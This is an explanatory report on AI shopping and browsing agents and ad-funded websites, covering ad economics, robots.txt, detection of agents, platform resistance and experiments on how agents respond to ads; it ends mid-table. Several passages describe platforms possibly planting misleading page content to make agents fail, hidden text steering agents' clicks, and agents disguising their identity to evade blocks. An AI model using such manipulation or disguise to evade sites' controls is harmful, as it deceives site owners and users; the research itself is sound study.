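# AI agents, advertising-funded platforms and the websites that block them

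## How websites earn money from human attention, and what an AI agent changes

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks on websites or in apps at a person's request. For example, someone asks for running shoes under $100 or a table for four on Friday, and the agent opens the sites, compares what they offer, and places the order or books the table. Many of those sites are free to visit and make their money from advertisers and sellers, who pay to be seen by visitors. When an agent visits, the ads are still on the page, but a person may never see them. In 2025 and 2026, several large websites blocked agents, sued the companies behind them or set terms for access, and lost advertising revenue is one possible reason.

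The main consumer agents of late 2026 include Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots, xAI's Grok and Instinct, which the French article *Les sites web tel qu'Amazon, Delta et JPMorgan Chase ferment leurs portes* lists. Google also has agents. Their makers promise help with anything from booking dinner to cleaning out an inbox or buying shoes, according to a Verge report quoted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026). The AI search company Perplexity offers Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, and OpenAI has a similar browser called Atlas.

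Manic (2026) explains in *What Personal AI Agents Like Meta Muse And OpenAI Dots Mean* that Muse and Dots reach a website through either a connector or a browser. A connector is a direct software link that lets the agent get a service's data without loading any pages. With a browser, the agent needs no special link and loads the same pages as everyone else, which is why this route causes most of the trouble.

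### How a visit becomes money

Advertisers spent $294.6 billion on the US internet in 2025, 13.9% more than the year before, according to the annual *Internet Advertising Revenue Report* (2026) from IAB, the industry's trade body, and the accounting firm PwC. Search advertising accounted for 38.8% of that. Another $81.6 billion went to display advertising, which covers banners, sponsorships and "native" advertisements made to resemble the content around them.

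Display advertising is the simplest case. When a browser loads a page, code in the page requests an advertisement for each empty slot from an advertising server, which often fills the slot after an automated auction among advertisers that lasts a fraction of a second. The site earns money for each impression, meaning one display of one advertisement. Advertisers usually pay per thousand impressions, a price known as CPM.

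IAB's *Anatomy of a Video Impression* (2024) allows a video impression to be counted only when a logging server receives and answers the browser's request for a tracking file that accompanies the advertisement. A stricter measure, the viewable impression, requires half of the advertisement's pixels to be on screen in the tab the user has open. Neither measure shows that a person looked. A browser controlled by an agent can request the same file and show the same pixels, so measurement companies try to filter out "invalid traffic", the industry's term for activity that does not come from a genuine audience.

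A sponsored listing is a product or result that a seller pays to have shown higher or more prominently. Search engines and marketplaces offer these listings, and the seller typically pays only when someone clicks. This business also assumes that the clicks come from people, and Google does not bill advertisers for clicks it identifies as coming from robots.

A marketplace that charges commission keeps a percentage of each sale, whether a person or an AI agent places the order, so this income doesn't depend on human attention. Publishers earn affiliate commissions when a reader follows a link from, for example, a vacuum cleaner review and then buys the product. This income is more fragile because a reader who gets the recommendation from an AI system instead usually won't see the publisher's link. AI answers rarely include affiliate links, according to MarTech's *What happens when no one clicks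 anymore*.

A subscription brings in the same fee each month whether or not the subscriber looks at anything, but people cancel services they no longer open. In *How AI Is Threatening Platforms' Revenue Streams*, Cui, van Esch and Kietzmann (2026) list weaker subscriber loyalty and lost advertising among the effects of agents.

Behavioural data earns money indirectly. A platform records what people search for, linger over and buy, then uses the record to choose recommendations and target advertisements. In *Superplatforms Are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that the largest platforms' business depends on controlling both this data and what users see. They predict that these platforms will resist agents because agents threaten both forms of control. When an agent buys shoes for someone, the order still shows just as clearly that the person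 wanted them, but the platform has no record of the person's hesitation beforehand, which would have shown what else they might buy.

### Crawlers, fetchers and browser agents

Automated programs have visited websites for decades, and most of the rules for them were written when nearly all of them were crawlers. A crawler is a program that collects many pages for a search index or for training a model, with no person waiting for the result. Sites can choose separately whether to admit two of OpenAI's crawlers, GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot. OpenAI says GPTBot gathers material that may go into training its models, while OAI-SearchBot finds pages to show in ChatGPT's search results.

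A user-triggered fetcher, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, retrieves a page to answer a question that a person has just asked an AI system. It might read a single article, which the person may never open. A fetcher that takes only the text of a page doesn't need to load the advertisements, and if it doesn't load them, there is no ad impression to count or filter.

A browser agent goes further and operates a web browser. It reads pages, clicks and types, often in the user's own logged-in account. The companies do not always distinguish such agents from tools that only fetch pages. Google-Agent, for example, navigates the web and performs actions for the user, but Google lists it as a user-triggered fetcher, alongside a tool that only reads pages aloud.

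One old tool site owners have for telling these visitors apart is the user-agent string, a label that a browser or bot sends with each request to identify itself. The string from OpenAI's fetcher contains "ChatGPT-User/1.0", while the one from an ordinary Chrome browser names Chrome. A program can send a false label, so OpenAI and Google also publish the network addresses their bots use, and many websites look for other technical and behavioural signs that a visitor is software.

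The other tool is robots.txt, a public file in which a website states which bots may visit which pages. A short one might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /checkout/
```

The first pair of lines is a request that OpenAI's training crawler stay away from the whole site, and the second is a request that every other crawler keep out of the checkout pages. Martijn Koster devised the convention in 1994. In the formal standard, *RFC 9309*, Koster, Illyes and colleagues describe rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and state that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". A site owner who wants to keep someone out needs a password or some other real barrier.

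Whether robots.txt applies to AI agents is disputed. Google says its common crawlers always obey the file, but its user-triggered fetchers, including Google-Agent, generally ignore it because a user requested the visit. OpenAI now takes a similar position, saying that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to its own fetcher, ChatGPT-User. OpenAI's documentation used to say that robots.txt applied to all three of its bots, but the company removed ChatGPT-User from that sentence on 9 December 2025, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*.

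For a site that relies on advertising, a visit from an AI agent is worth a different amount than a visit from a person. The companies' argument that an agent helping a person shouldn't have to consult robots.txt treats the two visits as equal. The argument has some merit, because the person could have opened the page without consulting the file.

Browser agents are the hardest to control with robots.txt, because they may not identify themselves. Google-Agent gives its name, but Muse browses the web as the user's own activity, according to *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks* (Manic, 2026). A robots.txt rule can address a bot only by name, so it does little against an agent that looks like a customer.

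### One purchase, step by step

Gilit Saporta runs the fraud and AI lab at DoubleVerify, a company that advertisers use to check whether their ads reached real people. In MediaPost's *In Industry First, DoubleVerify Will Validate Non-Human Agent Traffic*, Saporta describes shopping for children's hair products without having time to visit each website.

1. Saporta opens Comet, types "find me something with a peach flavor" and gives the browser permission to shop.
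2. The agent opens a shop's website. An agent built into a browser can work from the user's own computer and internet connection. Others work remotely: ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, ran in a virtual computer of its own, as The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks* explained at the time.
3. The page loads, advertisements included. The AI model receives it as a screenshot, as text with a list of the buttons and fields, or as both.
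4. The model picks one action, such as typing "peach shampoo" into the search box. The browser carries it out, the page changes, and the model receives the new page and picks again. This loop repeats through search results, filters and product pages. Sponsored listings sit among the results, and the agent may choose one or pass over it.
5. The agent puts a product in the basket and goes to the checkout. If Saporta is already logged in, the shop has an address and a card on file. If not, the agent has to stop and ask. Agents commonly ask for approval before paying, too.
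6. The shop takes the order, and the agent reports back.

Saporta's part in this may come to one typed sentence and one approval. The shop's records can look like those of any other sale.

The middle steps often go wrong. Giacomo Zecchini of the consultancy Merj began testing browser agents on real sites in November 2025. One test used two buttons with misleading ARIA labels, the hidden descriptions that screen readers use to tell blind people what a button does. Zecchini argues in *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix* (2026) that building pages to accessibility standards also helps agents. An agent may therefore rely partly on text that sighted shoppers never see, and a banner's eye-catching colour and movement may have no effect on it. Zecchini warns that such findings date quickly, because a task that an agent failed in December may be easy for its successor.

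### What the site loses

Take a news site that lives on display advertising. It receives 1,000 visits, each visitor opens 3 pages, each page carries 4 advertisements, and advertisers pay $5 per thousand impressions. (The figures are illustrative.)

1,000 visits × 3 pages × 4 advertisements = 12,000 impressions

12,000 ÷ 1,000 × $5 = $60

If agents make 200 of the 1,000 visits and the advertisements shown to them earn nothing, the site loses the $12 it would have earned from those 2,400 impressions. Its revenue falls from $60 to $48, but its costs stay the same because it still has to write the articles and serve the pages.

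The example assumes that each agent's visit replaces a person's. If the 200 agent visits come on top of 1,000 human ones, the site still earns its $60 and pays only for some extra traffic. Its loss depends on how many people stay away. When a fetcher reads a single page for someone who would otherwise have come, the site can lose the revenue from a full three-page visit.

It also assumes that advertisements shown to agents earn nothing, which is only roughly true. Integral Ad Science, a competitor of DoubleVerify, told Digiday (*When bots look like buyers*) that it reports self-declared AI agents as invalid traffic, so that advertisers do not pay for them. But Adalytics, which investigates the advertising trade, found video advertisements for Lego, Visa and other brands going to bots that had openly declared themselves, and an agent that looks like a person may escape the filters altogether.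 The site then keeps its $60, and the advertiser has paid $12 to show advertisements to software.

Advertisers who suspect this can stop buying from the site altogether, rather than just withhold the $12. Justin Wohl, who works for the online magazine Salon, told Digiday that a mid-sized buyer had stopped all its spending there after a report of invalid traffic, which Wohl attributed to a spike in visits by agents. In the example, losing a buyer that accounts for a third of the remaining income would cost the site another $16, more than it lost from the agents' visits. However, this is one publisher's account of one buyer. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which also sells advertising for publishers, saw "more fear right now than reality", having looked for such traffic and not found enough to worry about.

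That was soon after Atlas launched, but later evidence also points to a modest loss so far. In a September 2026 paper urging the industry to change how it settles payments, STEP Network (2026), which sells advertising, concedes that undeclared agents still account for a minority of impressions on the open web, and that the immediate effect on revenue is limited for many publishers. This concession is more credible because it weakens the company's own case for urgency. Larger figures for bot traffic can mislead because they include bots that don't shop on anyone's behalf. DoubleVerify measured an 86% rise in general invalid traffic in the second half of 2024, but attributed it mainly to AI crawlers and scrapers.

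Advertisers may also begin to pay for agents' visits. An agent sent to buy shampoo represents someone who wants shampoo, and AdExchanger's *Advertising's Next Audience Isn't Human* argues that the advertising industry should value such visits differently from those of other bots. Nobody has yet settled how to count them. The Media Rating Council accredits audience measurement in the United States, and its *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) lists advertisements shown to an agent acting for a person among its "grey-areas". The council expects to finish new standards in phases into early 2027.

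A marketplace differs because it also earns money from the sale. Suppose it takes a 15% commission and charges sellers $1 for each click on a sponsored listing. If a shopper clicks a sponsored listing and then buys a $40 pair of shoes, the marketplace earns $6 in commission and $1 for the click. If an agent places the same order without a billable click, the marketplace still earns the $6, so in this example it loses only $1.

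But most people who click do not buy. If ten shoppers each click one sponsored listing and one of them orders the shoes, the marketplace earns $16, with $10 from clicks and $6 from commission. If ten agents shop instead and one places an order, it earns only the $6. The ten agents would have to place at least three orders for the marketplace to earn more than it did from people. That could happen, since people tend to send an agent shopping when they already mean to buy. But Cui and colleagues expect agents to reduce transaction fees as well, and Lin and colleagues describe how sellers could deal with agents directly and leave the marketplace out. Amazon earns both commissions and advertising fees, so it could lose income from both. A shop that sells only its own goods and carries no advertising has no advertising income to lose, and it makes the same margin on an agent's order as on a person's.

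## The argument that large platforms must resist AI agents

In May 2025, before most of the disputes between websites and AI agents had begun, Lin and colleagues posted a position paper on "superplatforms", companies such as Amazon and Google that bring many other firms' services together in one place. In this first version, they argued that superplatforms "have to attack AI agents" to keep control of the point where people enter the digital world. They revised the paper in November 2026.

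The argument is based on gatekeeping theory, which began with the psychologist Kurt Lewin. In 1943 he asked how food reaches a family's table. It arrives through channels such as the shop and the garden, and whoever controls the gate to a channel decides what the family eats. Media scholars later applied the idea to editors, who decide which events become news. Lin and colleagues see superplatforms as today's gatekeepers because they decide which shop, video or restaurant people see first. An agent receives a person's request before any app is open, so the agent's maker controls an earlier gate.

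Five claims lead from there to the conclusion:

1. Superplatforms make their money by controlling traffic and the data that traffic produces.
2. Agents take over both.
3. A superplatform cannot respond by launching its own agent, because that agent would not work across other companies' services.
4. Charging agents for an API, the kind of direct link between programs that a connector uses, does not help either. An agent that works through the screen never calls the API.
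5. Superplatforms may therefore turn to active disruption, which means making agents fail at their tasks.

### Control of traffic and data

The argument's premise is sound for companies that depend on advertising. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) likewise attributes platforms' market power to their control of feeds, search rankings and recommendations.

A platform that earns commission may gain from AI agents. In *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) model a platform that hosts two of three competing products and earns commission only on those two. An AI system that can find all three may lower the platform's profit, because some orders go to the outside seller, but it may also raise that profit through higher prices. People who compare products themselves give too much weight to whichever difference stands out, and when that is price, sellers have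 to keep prices down. An agent gives quality its full weight, so the maker of the best product can charge more, and the platform takes a percentage of the higher price. The model contains no advertising, and the platform chooses the AI system itself, so the result doesn't cover an outside agent that skips sponsored listings.

Lin and colleagues forecast that agents will take over traffic and data. They support this with test scores: 92.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra at finding obscure information on the web, 81.0% for a small model called UI-Voyager-4B on tasks in real Android apps, and 78.8% for ByteDance's Seed2.1 Pro on desktop computer tasks. These scores are evidence that agents can do the work, but Lin and colleagues concede that they largely assume people will hand it over, leaving aside habit, trust and brand loyalty.

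Figures on adoption are ambiguous. Guo and colleagues cite Adobe's finding that traffic from generative AI tools to US retail sites grew 693.4% year on year in the 2025 holiday season, from a modest base. But if most of those visitors were people following a link, the AI tool had chosen the shop for them and they still saw the shop's pages.

Lin and colleagues consider an alternative view, that platforms' data will protect them. A platform holds years of searches and purchases, while a new agent knows little about its user and works slowly. People may therefore keep going straight to the platform, which can strengthen its lead without attacking anyone. They reply that this only delays the shift to agents. An agent that books a person's flight, hotel and restaurant learns things that none of the three services knows, while each service gets a poorer record of what the person considered.

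The reply is persuasive about the direction of change but doesn't cover its timing. It could have made a stronger case, since an agent working in someone's logged-in account can often read the order history that the platform spent years collecting.

### A platform's own agent

In 2025 there was some reason to think that a platform's agent would work only within that platform. *The Agentic Economy* (2025) describes "agentic walled gardens", with Meta as its example. In March of that year, Meta gave businesses on Facebook and Instagram free service agents that only users of those platforms could reach.

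The claim has become harder to defend because large platforms now run their own shopping agents. Amazon's Shop Direct includes more than 100 million products from over 400,000 outside merchants, according to Guo and colleagues. A feature called Buy for Me can buy tens of millions of those products on the shopper's behalf. Meta's Muse also shops on other companies' sites.

A narrower version of the claim still holds. A small merchant usually welcomes an order from Amazon's software, but a rival superplatform has less reason to. A company with its own agent gains by keeping competitors' agents off its site, but it also needs other sites to stay open to its own agent.

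### Agents that use the screen

Lin and colleagues think fees will fail because an agent can click and type just as its user would, which makes it hard to detect and therefore hard to charge. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* likewise argues that blocking will fail, since agents can scroll, click and pause like people.

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested this in *FP-Agent*. They built a website where visitors could book a flight, shop and post in a forum. Seven browser agents, including Atlas and Comet, completed 1,000 runs each, and 56 students did the same tasks. The agents typed, scrolled and moved the mouse differently from the students. Some, for instance, pasted whole phrases where a person would type, or jumped to a button without moving the pointer across the page. A classifier that used such signs detected all seven agents. Commercial bot detection from Cloudflare, which carries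 and protects traffic for many websites, detected one.

Screen-using agents can be detected, although a widely used product missed most of them. Detection may become harder, because Wang and colleagues expect that future agents may behave more like people. Lin and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark, partly their own work, for making phone-operating agents behave this way.

Agents that identify themselves are much easier to stop. For *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026), Chen, Chen and Karray used the same program under different user-agent strings to request pages from 4,705 popular websites in October 2026. When the program called itself ChatGPT-User, 21% of the sites refused it. In a smaller sample, about 61% of the refusals under AI names disappeared when the program called itself Chrome. Fees and blocks can therefore work on agents that identify themselves, but they also give agents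 a reason to hide their identity.

### From resistance to disruption

A platform that cannot tell agents from people has to treat both alike. Lin and colleagues conclude that any disruption would therefore have to rely on page content that misleads software but that people overlook. It would also have to work on agents whose design the platform doesn't know and whose tasks it cannot predict. They acknowledge that content strong enough to mislead many different agents is hard to keep inconspicuous. They do not mention that tampering with the hidden labels that screen readers use could harm blind customers.

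Chen and colleagues looked for text that sites sent to declared AI visitors but withheld from browsers. A manual review found text addressed to AI systems on four sites. Two had documentation for coding agents, one had an introduction for AI readers, and one, a major news publisher, had sponsored copy from a bank. None of it was meant to make an agent fail. The search covered only public pages in a single week, so it cannot rule out sabotage inside a shopping app. It would also treat content sent to everyone as normal, and Lin and colleagues expect disruption to take that form. Still, the researchers found no covert interference, although about a fifth of sites openly refused AI visitors.

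Even the open refusals often had little to do with attention. Chen and colleagues asked Anthropic's real fetcher to retrieve 180 pages that had blocked their imitation of it. It obtained 77% of them, and the sites blocked it on only 2%. In most of the remaining cases, the fetcher itself did not request the page because of robots.txt or a similar opt-out. Most of these sites had blocked the imitation because it couldn't prove its identity. A site protecting its advertising would have blocked the real fetcher too, since it brings no more human viewers than the imitation.

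Openly refusing agents is also simpler than sabotaging them. According to *Delegation Rights* (2026), a blanket ban on agents that users have authorised may shield a platform from a new layer of intermediaries. Such a ban would achieve most of what Lin and colleagues expect from disruption without the platform having to deceive its customers.

The other alternative view in the position paper is that platforms and agents could complement each other. The agent would work out what the person wants, and the platform would supply the catalogue, payment, delivery and trust. If they shared revenue, the platform might get more completed orders and spend less on finding customers. Lin and colleagues answer that only one gatekeeper can connect directly to the user. In their view, once the agent is that gatekeeper, its maker controls ranking and pricing, and the platform becomes a back-end utility with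 thinner margins.

That answer depends on customers having only one route to a shop. People already reach the same shop through a search engine, an app or a typed address, and no one route has eliminated the others. A shop that refuses agents may also lose the order to a competitor that admits them. The answer is strongest for a platform so large that people would give up their agent before the platform.

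The 2026 revision is more cautious. Although its title describes superplatforms as "strategically compelled to counteract" agents, its text treats adversarial disruption as possible but not inevitable. In this version, the conflict may end in cooperation, restricted access or countermeasures, depending on economic and governance conditions. Lin and colleagues still expect the underlying competitive pressure to persist despite partnerships.

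The paper's argument supports the claim that large platforms have an incentive to resist AI agents, but not that they are "compelled" to. Compulsion would require every other course to cost the platform more, and the paper offers no figures to show that. Because the forecast allows for cooperation, restriction and attack, no single case can refute it, but a pattern across many cases could. If Lin and colleagues are right, companies that depend most on attention should resist hardest, and companies that earn mainly from completed sales should give way sooner. The response of China's large apps to the Doubao phone assistant is the closest match to their original forecast so far.

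### The attention lemons model

*AI Agents and the Attention Lemons Problem in Two-Sided Ad Markets* (Hasan, 2025) mathematically models the advertising part of the conflict that Lin and colleagues describe in words. The term "lemons problem" comes from George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, in which buyers who cannot tell a good car from a "lemon" will pay only an average price for either.

Hasan assumes that an impression is worth *v* to an advertiser if a person sees it and nothing if an agent loads it. Agents account for a share *a* of all traffic. Advertisers know this share but cannot tell which impressions belong to agents. In a competitive market they pay the average value:

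price = v × (1 − a)

Suppose human impressions are worth $10 per thousand and 30% of all impressions come from undetected agents. Of every thousand impressions, the 700 from humans are worth $7 in total and the 300 from agents are worth nothing, so an informed buyer pays at most $7. At that price, the buyer pays $4.90 for the human impressions, $2.10 less than they are worth, and $2.10 for the agent impressions, so the two errors cancel out. A buyer who didn't know about the agents would pay $10 and lose $3.

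In this example, the site earns less only because agents have replaced people, as with the news site earlier. Mixing people with agents doesn't reduce its revenue. If the site could separate the 700 human impressions and sell them at the full $10 rate, it would still earn $7.

Mixing human and agent traffic does matter when sites have different shares of each, a case Hasan's model leaves out. If every site charges advertisers the same $7, a site with an entirely human audience is underpaid, while one where agents make up 60% of traffic gets $7 for something worth $4. The first site then has a reason to leave the market, as owners of good cars do in Akerlof's used-car market.

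People in the model use an agent whenever the benefit to them exceeds the bother. They ignore the lost advertising value, *v*, so too many people delegate whenever *v* exceeds the AI company's profit per task, *m*. Hasan proposes a fee of *v* − *m* for each delegation. For example, if an impression is worth one cent ($10 per thousand) and the AI company earns 0.4 cents from the task, the fee is 0.6 cents. A government could collect it as a tax and might use the proceeds to compensate publishers, or publishers could jointly demand it from AI companies, which would pass it on to users. The calculation counts everything advertisers pay as a benefit to society. This overstates the benefit, because some advertising only moves a sale from one seller to another.

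A single publisher can do nothing, block agents or charge them a toll, and Hasan proves that the toll always earns the most. The proof depends on two strong assumptions. One is that advertisers pay the same diluted price to a publisher that has blocked every agent, because they cannot verify that it has. Suppose that half the people whose agents the site blocks come back in person:

| The site's choice | Impressions sold | Price per thousand | Revenue |
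|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 1,000 | $7 | $7.00 |
| Blocks agents, and buyers cannot verify it | 850 | $7 | $5.95 |
| Blocks agents, and buyers can verify it | 850 | $10 | $8.50 |

Verification turns blocking from the worst choice into one that is better than doing nothing, before subtracting the cost of blocking. Hasan assumes that publishers can already recognise agents well enough to block or charge them, so the missing piece in the model is a way for publishers to prove to advertisers which visitors are agents.

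The other assumption is that AI companies will pay. Hasan's example is an agent that needs the methods section of a particular paper in *Nature*, which has no substitute. An agent looking for running shoes can try another shop, and Hasan accepts that tolls might no longer be the winning strategy where substitutes are easy to find. Chen and colleagues found that only 3.9% of refusals to AI visitors were requests for payment.

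The model also has a tipping point, a share of agent traffic beyond which no publisher can cover its costs. If the site in the example has costs of $6 and collects no tolls, it fails once agents exceed 40% of traffic. Hasan's proof that such a point exists assumes that no publisher could survive on tolls alone, which makes collapse unavoidable at some level of agent traffic. The model uses no data and does not estimate that level. Hasan names empirical testing as the most promising next step.

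Some advertisers already pay to show ads to AI agents, though the model values those impressions at zero. Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* reports that the magazine made text-only copies of its pages for AI systems and sold advertising in them, with Ally Bank among the first buyers. If agent impressions were worth $2 per thousand, the average price in the example would rise from $7 to $7.60. Experiments would be needed to establish whether agents respond to such ads.

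### What filtering can fix

The advertising industry has a partial answer to undetected agents, because measurement companies filter out invalid traffic before advertisers pay. The example shows what that can achieve when buyers are well informed:

| Agent impressions removed | Impressions left to sell | Price per thousand | Site's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 300 | 1,000 | $7.00 | $7 |
| 200 of 300 | 800 | $8.75 | $7 |
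| 300 of 300 | 700 | $10.00 | $7 |

Better filtering of agents corrects the price of ads but doesn't change the site's revenue. It protects advertisers who don't know how many of a site's visitors are agents, and it helps sites with mostly human audiences stand out. It cannot bring back people who have stopped visiting, and a filter that misclassifies people as agents costs the site money.

Filters are also far from complete. The Media Rating Council's *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) applies only to measurement companies that undergo the Council's audits, which leaves out much of the industry. Adalytics found that some of the bots receiving video advertisements were running in Google's own cloud data centres. A browser agent on someone's home computer is much harder to filter out than a bot that identifies itself and runs in a data centre, which should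 be the easiest kind to remove.

It is also unclear how a filter should treat an agent that is shopping for a real customer. *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025), the Media Rating Council's response to Adalytics, says that the council classifies traffic as valid or invalid and avoids the word "fraud", which implies intent. A filter could therefore discount an agent's impression without accusing anyone. But Publir, an advertising company, objects in *When Ad Exchanges Start Calling Agentic Traffic 'Invalid'* that sorting traffic into human and bot no longer works when the bot represents a buyer. The council has not yet released its new standards.

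### Agents as the next gatekeepers

Lin and colleagues expect agents to become "the next dominant gatekeepers". If they are right, switching to agents won't stop people's attention from being sold, because the agent's maker can sell it instead. OpenAI has begun testing advertisements for US users of ChatGPT's free and lower-cost tiers, as *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports.

That puts AI companies in direct competition with the sites their agents visit. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) describes a three-way conflict in which publishers want agents to pass on their advertisements, AI companies earn nothing by doing so, and users would prefer not to see any. It suggests either sharing the revenue or requiring agents to carry publishers' advertisements, much as some broadcasting rules require operators to carry certain channels. It argues that neither would be politically straightforward.

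An agent's maker would have power even without selling advertisements, because its software decides which products make the shortlist. Even a shortlist chosen honestly can harm shoppers. Guo and colleagues describe shoppers who would choose the best product over the cheapest. When the best is shown beside a mid-priced product instead, some switch to the mid-priced one because the price difference now stands out, and the quality they give up is worth more than the money they save.

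Competition among agents could limit this power. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models an AI company with no competitors that sells plans with and without advertising. Advertising funds a useful service for people who would otherwise get none. But the company also makes its middle plans worse than it would without advertising, which discourages premium subscribers from downgrading and lets it charge them more. A company with rivals would find it harder to do this.

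*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) counters that agents merely displace the intermediaries that already stand between creators and their audiences, and that agents could pay creators directly in very small amounts. *The Agentic Economy* describes an open "web of agents" in which people own their agents and use them much as they use browsers now. Both outcomes depend heavily on how easily people can change agents, and an agent that holds someone's passwords, payment cards and shopping history is harder to leave than a browser. If the agent's maker sells placement, a shoe company that once paid Amazon for the top position in a list of search results will pay that maker instead, and the shopper may never see the list.

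## Experiments on whether AI agents respond to advertisements

Hasan's model assumes that an advertisement is worth nothing when an AI agent loads it. Researchers have tested how agents respond to advertisements in mock shops and copied websites since early 2025, and the assumption fits some advertisements much better than others. It can rest on any of three claims:

- **Agents do not see advertisements.** The content never reaches the AI model, or reaches it in a form it cannot use.
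- **Agents see advertisements and discount them.** A "Sponsored" tag makes an agent less likely to choose a product.
- **Other features of a page influence agents.** A product may gain from its place in the list, or from a line such as "our best-selling model", whether or not anyone paid for it.

The newest results mostly concern agents discounting sponsored products. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested shopping agents in a mock shop in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* On a later poster, they report results for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. A sponsored tag still lowered a product's chance of selection, and an endorsement from the platform still raised it. They don't give the size of either effect on the poster.

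*Advertising to Agents* (2026) examines how AI agents choose an outside software tool from a list of descriptions. Five models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose between a tool with a neutral description and one with a description written to appeal to them. When "[SPONSORED]" was added to the appealing description, four of the models chose that tool less often, by 26 to 34 percentage points. Four of the five still chose it more than half the time. The experiment used only subject areas in which wording had already swayed models strongly, so appealing wording probably has a weaker effect in general.

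The models in these tests were available by May 2026, and most of the detailed figures below come from 2025 models.

### Advertisements that agents miss

In *Are AI Agents Interacting with Online Ads?*, Stöckl and Nitu (2025) built a hotel-booking site with filters, a grid of hotels, a banner and a sponsored listing that blended in with the grid. They wrote ten requests, such as "Book me the cheapest romantic holiday", and ran each one ten times per agent. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash used the site through Browser Use, a program that passes the page's underlying code to a model and carries out the clicks the model chooses. OpenAI's Operator, an early browser agent, worked from screenshots.

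In one version of the site, the banner's offer was ordinary text. In another, the banner was an image with a clickable button on top. Each row below covers 100 runs:

| Model | Banner | Banner clicks | Sponsored-listing clicks | Completed bookings | Bookings through either advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Text | 59 | 12 | 84 | 65 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Text | 59 | 0 | 70 | 51 |
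| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Text | 29 | 3 | 43 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | Image | 18 | 44 | 85 | 60 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Image | 27 | 1 | 70 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Image | 47 | 4 | 70 | 51 |

With the text banner, about three quarters of each model's bookings came through an advertisement. Operator clicked the banner 47 times and the sponsored listing 20 times, and completed a booking in every run.

It is less clear that the advertisements persuaded the agents. The banner offered a discounted romantic break in Paris, and most of the requests were for a romantic holiday. The advertised hotel also appeared in the grid, and every version of the site included the advertisements, so an agent might have booked the hotel without seeing an advertisement for it. When the request was for something cheap, the models picked a €139 country hotel in at least 90% of runs, whatever the banner offered.

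When the banner was an image, Claude made about half as many bookings through it, but it chose the advertised hotel from the grid another 24 times and mentioned the banner's offer in its reasons each time. A site that charged per click would have earned no advertising fee from those 24 choices, although the banner apparently influenced them.

For the two requests that mentioned Valentine's Day, Stöckl and Nitu also put the word "Valentine's" in the sponsored listing's picture. The four agents' combined selections of that hotel rose from 1 in 80 runs to 25. The models could therefore use words in a picture, at least when those words matched the request.

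The best evidence that agents miss advertisements comes from a follow-up study, *Machine-Readable Ads* (Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl, 2025). The researchers copied the website of an Austrian newspaper, the *Tiroler Tageszeitung*, and asked the same agents to take out a subscription. Image banners at the sides of the page linked to the subscription offer. No agent clicked one, even after the researchers added an "Order Now" button to the image. When they placed a real button over each banner, Claude and GPT-4o clicked a banner in 7 of 10 runs and Gemini in 5. With hidden text describing the banner, the agents clicked in 9 or 10 of 10 runs.

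An agent that didn't click the banner may still have noticed it. The page also had a "Subscribe" link at the top, and the agents tended to take the first adequate option. Operator, which could see the picture, used that link every time. But the other three agents clicked the real buttons even though the link was still there, so the way the banner was built affected whether software that reads a page's code clicked it.

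The agents also scrolled little, and none reached a discount code placed ten screens down an endless feed. Claude scrolled an average of 2.5 times per run, and the other two models less than once. Another code appeared for two seconds in a 12-second video, and GPT-4o caught it in one of ten runs, by luck. Newer agents may well scroll further, but an agent that takes occasional screenshots can still miss much of a video.

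The claim that agents do not see advertisements therefore fits picture banners, video and anything far down the page, which together make up much of display advertising, but it fits text offers and sponsored listings poorly. In the newspaper test, the researchers asked the agents to enter any prize draw they found, and the site advertised one that required a paid subscription. GPT-4o and Claude bought the subscription in all ten runs and Gemini in seven, using fictitious card details from the prompt.

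### The cost of a sponsored tag

Stöckl and Nitu wrote their own advertisements, so they could not separate the effect of the label from the appeal of the offer. Allouah and colleagues solved this problem by randomising everything the agent saw. Their mock shop showed eight products in two rows of four, in categories from toothpaste to washing machines. For each trial, as the team's slides explain, the software did the following:

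1. It shuffled the eight positions.
2. It put a "Sponsored" tag on one to four products, an "Overall Pick" tag on a product without one, and a tag warning of low stock on a product with neither.
3. It multiplied each price and each number of reviews by a random factor.
4. It moved each star rating up or down by at most 80% of its distance from five stars.

The agent then chose one product. Because the tags fell at random, better products were no more likely to carry them, and any difference in selection came from the tag itself. The researchers analysed nearly 4,000 such choices per model with a conditional logit, a standard statistical model of choice. It gives each product a score, *U*, which adds up the effects of its position, tags, price, rating and reviews, plus a constant for the product itself. The chance that the agent chooses product *i* is then:

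chance of *i* = exp(*Uᵢ*) ÷ [exp(*U₁*) + … + exp(*U₈*)]

For GPT-4.1, a sponsored tag lowered a product's score by 0.248, which multiplies its odds of selection by exp(−0.248), or 0.78. A product with a 10% chance of selection has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. The tag lowers those odds to 0.087, which is a chance of 8.0%.

The table shows what happens to a product that starts at 10%. The first three rows are the researchers' own figures, and the others follow from their estimates in the same way:

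| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
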